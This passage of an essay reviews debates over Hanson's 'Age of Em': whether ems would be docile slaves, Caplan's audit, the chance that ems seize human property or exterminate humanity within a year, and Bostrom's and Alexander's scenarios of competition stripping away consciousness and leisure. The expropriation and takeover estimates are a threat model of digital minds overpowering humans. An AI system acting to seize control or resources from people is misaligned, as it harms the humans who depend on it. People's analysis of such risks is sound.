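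Even accurate historical figures are a poor guide to how many ems would be slaves. An em owner could make a million more slaves in an afternoon, whereas past slave populations, as Hanson himself explains, usually shrank until a war replenished them, because raising children took too long to be profitable.

Hanson's best reply is that low wages leave a slave owner little to gain. Suppose a free em earns 10% more than its hardware costs. An owner who pays only for the hardware saves at most that 10%, so slavery loses money if resentment cuts output by more than about 9%, even before the cost of supervision. But if wages stay at four times hardware costs, which Hanson's estimate allows, an owner could lose almost three-quarters of the output and still make a profit. Slavery would therefore be most tempting early on, while ems are scarce and well paid, so the law and the volunteers' expectations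 would matter most then.

The right to leave is also central to Chomanski's account of vulnerability. Under the definition he adopts, someone is vulnerable when they need something that only one other party can provide and that party is free to withhold it. An em that can move between many competing hardware providers is therefore much safer than one that can't. This is partly why Chomanski prefers competing protective institutions to a single central one, though competition doesn't help an em whose owner controls every copy.

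### Would employers select docile minds?

Hanson found no data on docility among slaves. In personality research, he reports, docility correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly with neuroticism, which hurts. Caplan answers that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them. The disagreement is partly between output and profit, since a docile worker could produce less and still leave its owner with more. When wages are near subsistence, though, the owner can accept little loss of output in exchange for obedience.

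Caplan said that if ems would be docile slaves, as he believed, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checked pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". Hanson redid the count in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four of the 23 quoted passages as misread or impossible to judge, which left 12 disagreements out of 19, or 63%. Six of those came from Caplan's view that ems would be "robot-like", and Hanson put the figure at 31% without them.

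That last number counts all six disputed passages as correct. Excluding them gives six disagreements out of 13, or 46%. Either way, the audit measures how far Caplan agrees with the book, and it is mainly useful for showing that docility accounts for half of his objections. Hanson asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who resemble robots, and pointed out that Caplan had cited no research.

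### What would happen to biological humans?

Hanson hopes that biological humans will become something like retirees. They would own the whole economy at the start, and ems might leave their property alone because robbing them would endanger laws and markets that ems also depend on. Humans would be rich as a group, but most people own little besides their ability to work, and Hanson warns that anyone without assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement may starve.

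Caplan's objection is that a year is a very long time for ems. If each em generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about 100 generations pass in a human year, the chance that it happens within the year is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

The 0.5% figure is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on assumptions about later generations. The first generation's risk is 0.5% in every row below.

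| Assumption | Chance of expropriation within a year |
|---|---|
| Constant, independent risk over 100 generations | 39% |
| The same risk over 40 generations | 18% |
| Risk rises steadily to 1.5% over 100 generations | 63% |
| A 10% chance that ems are hostile, with a 5% risk per generation, and otherwise no risk | 10% |

At a thousand times human speed, ems would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, or 40 generations of 25 years. To fit Caplan's hundred generations into that year, each would have to last only ten years, or the ems would have to run faster. He argued on Econlib that the risk would probably rise, because ems would soon develop a separate identity and social network. The last row assumes that the generations aren't independent. If the danger lies mostly in what ems are like to begin with, each peaceful generation is evidence that they are safe, and the total risk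 can never exceed the 10% chance that they are hostile.

Caplan doesn't expect any of this himself, because he thinks docile ems would pose no threat. His sum applies to Hanson's ems, who have ordinary human ambitions. Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could offer few guarantees. That doesn't fully answer Caplan, who had asked whether the sum was wrong and, if so, why.

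After debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%, not at least, and wasn't sure what he had said. Even as an upper limit, 30% is a large risk for a scenario in which humans are expected to retire in comfort.

Hanson would accept a good deal of risk, judging by the ratings he had given Caplan that June. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible future) to 10 (the best), he rated humans continuing without any AI until they naturally die out at 2, and reaching the em stage at 5. If biological humans went extinct a year after that, the score would fall only to 4.9. Caplan was appalled, and Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the future as a whole is worth so much. But most of that value comes from ems and would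 not exist if they feel nothing.

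## Would competition remove what makes em lives valuable?

Even if the first ems are conscious and content, later ones may not be. A clan that finds a cheaper way to do its work can afford more copies, so after many rounds of copying, most ems will come from the clans that gave up the most for efficiency. Nick Bostrom worries that ems might eventually give up everything that made their lives worth living.

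Bostrom set out the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), and thanked Hanson for comments on it. He thinks the fact that evolution has produced consciousness and civilisation is weak evidence that it will keep producing things we value. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would be on one of the remaining planets and would see the same history of progress.

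### Bostrom's two futures

In Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, scientists learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload that can rent a better arithmetic module has little reason to do its own arithmetic, and soon it has little reason to put its own thoughts into words or run its own personal life. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The system that remains could be far cleverer than any person and still feel nothing, just as we assume a corporation feels nothing beyond what its staff feel.

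Bostrom says this might not happen if a mathematics module only works well when tailored to a particular language module, and both to a particular decision-making module. Whole minds of roughly human size would then be the efficient unit. He sees no good reason to count on this, since human minds may be efficient only because neurons can't be copied at will or wired into someone else's head. He mentions the economics literature on the similar question of when a firm does better to make something itself than to buy it, but doesn't use it to work out an answer. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists our present inability to outsource all our thinking among the constraints that technology may remove.

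In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious, but play, love, art and friendship become rare or vanish because they no longer give a competitive advantage. Selection might instead favour endless drudgery that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applies these ideas to a multipolar future, in which many agents compete and none has overall control. He adds that pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate an artificial mind, and that ems could lose their human form through a series of useful modifications. He called the end result "an uninhabited society" in the 2004 essay and a "Disneyland with no children" in the book, as quoted in Scott Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

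Bostrom presents this as an extreme case and claims only that we have no strong reason to be confident it won't happen. That claim is hard to refute, but it gives limited support to predictions that it will happen, since he offers no evidence that unconscious minds would do the work more cheaply.

Bostrom considers whether art and humour might survive because ems would still have to impress each other. Dancing and poetry have little direct use, and they may have evolved as signals of health, skill or status that are hard to fake. But much of the display in nature comes from sexual selection, and ems reproduce by copying. They could also prove their qualities with less effort. Lenders already judge wealth by bank statements rather than expensive watches, and an auditor might inspect an em's mind directly. Even if display survived, it might not be worth having. Bostrom's example is the potlatch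 of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

His doubts apply especially strongly in Hanson's world, because an employer choosing an em from a clan with a million working copies already has an excellent record of what that mind can do. The em therefore has little need to show off.

### How far would the slower lineage fall behind?

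Bostrom calls those who keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic agents". Competitors might take these agents' resources until the agents die out, or the agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking share of the population. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

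To illustrate how this could happen, suppose two lineages of ems start out equal in size. One reinvests all its income in more copies. The other spends a tenth of its income on things it enjoys, so it grows 10% more slowly. After the faster lineage has doubled *n* times, the slower one has doubled 0.9*n* times, and their relative size is

2^(0.9*n*) / 2^*n* = 2^(−0.1*n*)

Every ten doublings of the faster lineage therefore cut the slower one's relative size in half.

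| Doublings of the faster lineage | Time at one doubling a month | Slower lineage relative to the faster | Slower lineage relative to its own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 year | 0.44 | About 1,800 times larger |
| 24 | 2 years | 0.19 | About 3 million times larger |
| 100 | Just over 8 years | 0.001 | About 10^27 times larger |

Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two, so on these numbers the loss would be only partial by then. The ems who enjoy themselves still make up about 30% of the combined population after one year and 16% after two, and there are vastly more of them than at the start. If the same pressure continues long after that, their share falls almost to zero. Growth would probably hit physical limits well before the point shown in the table's last row. If the lineages then had to compete for a fixed stock of hardware, the slower-growing one could also shrink in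 absolute terms, unless property rights protected what it owned.

The result reverses if enjoyment makes ems better workers. Suppose the lineage that takes time off grows 10% faster than the one that never stops. If both start at the same size, the faster lineage is 2.3 times as large as its rival when the rival has doubled 12 times, and 5.3 times as large after 24 doublings.

Selection could also work much faster than the table suggests. A reader commenting on Hanson's post *Alexander on Age of Em* pointed out that copies of an em that does the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry. Employers could switch to them at once instead of waiting for the lineage to outgrow the others. With wages close to subsistence, the older ems couldn't cut their pay enough to compete. The reader added that plenty of people would look for such an improvement, because researchers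 who licensed one for 5% of the ems' wages would earn 5% of an entire industry's wages.

### Alexander's edited workers

Alexander had argued with Hanson about this before the book came out. In his 2014 essay he wrote that brutal competition, combined with the power to edit minds, must strip away everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. His Slate Star Codex review explains how employers might do this with the mind tweaks Hanson describes.

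Hanson suggests in the book that ems may suppress their sexuality with tweaks that act like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. Alexander expects this almost as soon as the em era begins, since a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do something similar. He also considers stimulants, whose main drawbacks today are addiction and harm to the body. An em has no body, and its employer can reload it from a backup if something goes wrong, so employers could keep the whole workforce on a drug that stops minds from wandering at all. Finally, a boss might control a worker's reward centre, the part of the brain that makes things feel good, to make the worker want only the task at hand.

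Alexander thinks this would be worse than slavery. The possibility also weakens Hanson's argument that resentment would make slavery unprofitable, because a boss with that switch could remove the resentment.

Alexander then imagines where such an economy might end up, borrowing from the writer Nick Land. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football. The company replaces the workers with robots, then the inventor and the chief executive with algorithms. Banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each step raises profits, but the resulting economy, though enormous, serves no one. Alexander calls this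 the Ascended Economy, and sees "almost no interesting difference" between it and an em world that makes full use of the tweaks.

Automation removes workers more easily than owners, because somebody still owns the company and can spend the profits. In Hanson's scenario, biological humans own a great deal and would keep buying things. Alexander's ending would require them to lose their property or become insignificant next to owners who reinvest everything. In the second case, shareholders who spend their profits would face the same problem as the slower lineage of ems.

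### What Hanson expects competition to keep

Hanson replied that Alexander has "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design". Breaks make people more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex help form those relationships.

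In the book, Hanson says that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores about 1% a minute. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover, so about a tenth of the workday has to be rest.

These figures are weaker evidence for leisure than they seem. A six-minute break leaves little room for a private life, and spurs can do without even that, since Hanson expects many of them to last only about an hour, roughly as long as a mind works well without a break. Using spurs is less of an answer to his points about wandering minds and friendships, because a copy that lasts an hour has no time to build a relationship or come across a problem nobody assigned it.

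Hanson also argues that the parts of the human mind exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to start from scratch. This is most convincing early on, when people can copy a brain but don't understand it, and so should be careful about what they remove. But Alexander points out that ems would make brain research far easier, since scientists could test a change on thousands of identical copies and reload any that it damaged. People may therefore come to understand the brain before the em era ends, and they would then have less reason to leave human nature intact.

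His third answer is that we already admire workaholics. Alexander has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his spare time. Hanson says an em economy would copy someone like him "pretty much just as he is", and doubts that drugs that made him forget sex and focus harder would improve his output. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only leisure gives life value. But Alexander mainly fears workers who can't think about anything except their jobs, and he isn't one of them, because he also writes about whatever interests him.

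Hanson had also argued, in *How Plastic Are Values?*, that people can learn to like whatever their world requires, within limits. He used examples from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. About a quarter of the world's adults regularly eat chili peppers, which evolved a chemical that causes mammals pain, and they come to enjoy the burn partly because people they admire do. In one experiment, people who had watched someone take electric shocks calmly showed lower stress and steadier heart rates when they were shocked themselves. This is some reason to expect future workers to be happy. It is less reason to expect them to keep art or friendship, because minds that can learn to enjoy almost anything can also learn not to miss these things.

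Hanson's reply to Alexander covers only the early em era, and he says he isn't offering "any long term assurances". *On Evolved Values*, which he posted in 2021, looks further ahead and comes closer to Bostrom's view. Human values are now a mess of habits and desires that evolution happened to favour. With enough further selection, Hanson expects our descendants to know, directly and abstractly, that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. With luck, he says, maximising reproduction might also serve some other set of values, but he thinks the conditions for this would be hard to maintain for long.

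### Whose values should judge the result?

Whether the outcome of competition would be good is a moral question, separate from the factual question of what competition selects, and productivity figures can't settle it. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome wouldn't be good.

Hanson's main moral argument, quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, compares his critics to parents who are thinking of disowning a child. If the child refuses to fight in a war, the parents should first ask whether patriotism is one of their core values or an opinion they picked up along the way. They should also look closely at how the child lives. Foragers often despised farming life and farmers often despised industrial life, but we would have advised both to study their descendants before rejecting them. Hanson asks readers likewise to learn what ems enjoy,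 what makes them proud and what they would criticise about us. If someone still wants to disown them after that, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

Alexander objects to people who approve of future values in advance. They reason that their ancestors were wrong to be shocked by secularism or racial equality, so they would be wrong to be shocked by whatever comes next. He thinks this reasoning works only because they picture a future slightly more progressive than the present. He once read a science fiction story set in an ordinary spacefaring future, except that rape was legal, and readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Alexander grants that a world of happy people working eighteen hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. He also admits that his values are provincial and arbitrary, but he wants to defend them anyway.

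This objection only partly applies to Hanson, who asks people to look before they judge, not to approve of whatever they find. Another problem with his advice is that the ems he wants us to listen to would be products of selection and mind tweaks. A worker whose employer has adjusted it to love its job will speak well of the job. Its happiness may be real, but its praise is weak evidence that the adjustment was a good idea.

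The fact that values have always changed is a weak reason to accept more change now. A reply to Hanson in the discussion of *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* notes that earlier humans didn't endorse value drift, the gradual change in what the dominant members of a society care about.

### Would it take a world government?

Bostrom argues that if competition leads somewhere terrible by default, only a singleton could prevent it. "Singleton" is his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

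He first considers preventing ruthlessly efficient minds from appearing. Checking each copy against the original would prevent random errors, but ems would still change as they learned and combined modules in new ways. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure in exchange for more copies of themselves. He therefore considers changing the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep an inner life, which would cost less than a ban because outsourcing could continue where it was most useful.

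Private spending probably wouldn't be enough. A million people might all want conscious beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution makes almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else. A single country that imposed the tax would fall behind countries that didn't, perhaps quickly, because ems copy themselves so fast.

The singleton could be, for example, a democratic world government, a dictatorship or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom warns that it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he leaves open what anyone should do about it now.

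Hanson accepts much of this argument but rejects the proposed remedy. In *On Evolved Values* he says the only solution he can see is for a strong government over the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He thinks such a civilisation would risk slowly rotting while it clung to its old values, and that this isn't worth the risk. Bostrom's tax is milder than a complete halt, but Hanson's post suggests a problem with it too. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who are best at winning its approval. Ems might evolve to qualify for the subsidy, perhaps by describing their inner lives very convincingly, without having what the subsidy was meant to protect.

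In later posts, Hanson treats competition as a possible solution to value drift. He argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that human norms now change quickly, with too little selection to weed out harmful ones, and that subsistence wages would put ems or other digital minds under much stronger selection pressure. He would accept changes in their values that were roughly like the changes humans would have gone through anyway. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that people will let capitalism shape AI cultures more freely than they let it shape human ones. His interview with The Trajectory is titled *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, but Bostrom's germs were adaptive too, so adaptiveness can't be all we want from a successor.

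These posts are also hard to reconcile with the book's cheerful account of em poverty. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson writes that digital minds earning subsistence wages could succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as our ancestors did.

Peter McCluskey, the investor who asked how far above subsistence ems would earn, is less worried than Bostrom. He notes that biological evolution could cause the same loss more slowly, so the risk isn't a special reason to oppose ems. If what we care about would be lost in a single step that people could detect, they might agree to forbid it. Agreeing would be harder if people lost a millionth of their humanity at a time and gained something each time. McCluskey also thinks that minds could enjoy work without losing much else of value, and that once civilisation has put all the matter it can reach to use, it could spend the rest of its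 time on fun.

He suggests that people might tolerate the worrying kinds of em until they reached about 1% of the population, and then suppress them. The earlier illustration gives this some support. With a 10% growth advantage, a lineage that starts at 1% takes about 66 doublings to reach half the population, or five and a half years at one doubling a month. That gives fast-running ems thousands of subjective years to react, but an em would spread much faster if employers could simply switch to it. McCluskey says enforcement would also require an authority that can inspect almost any software and understand it well enough to spot a disguised shortcut. Such an authority would already have much of the power that Bostrom wants to give a singleton.
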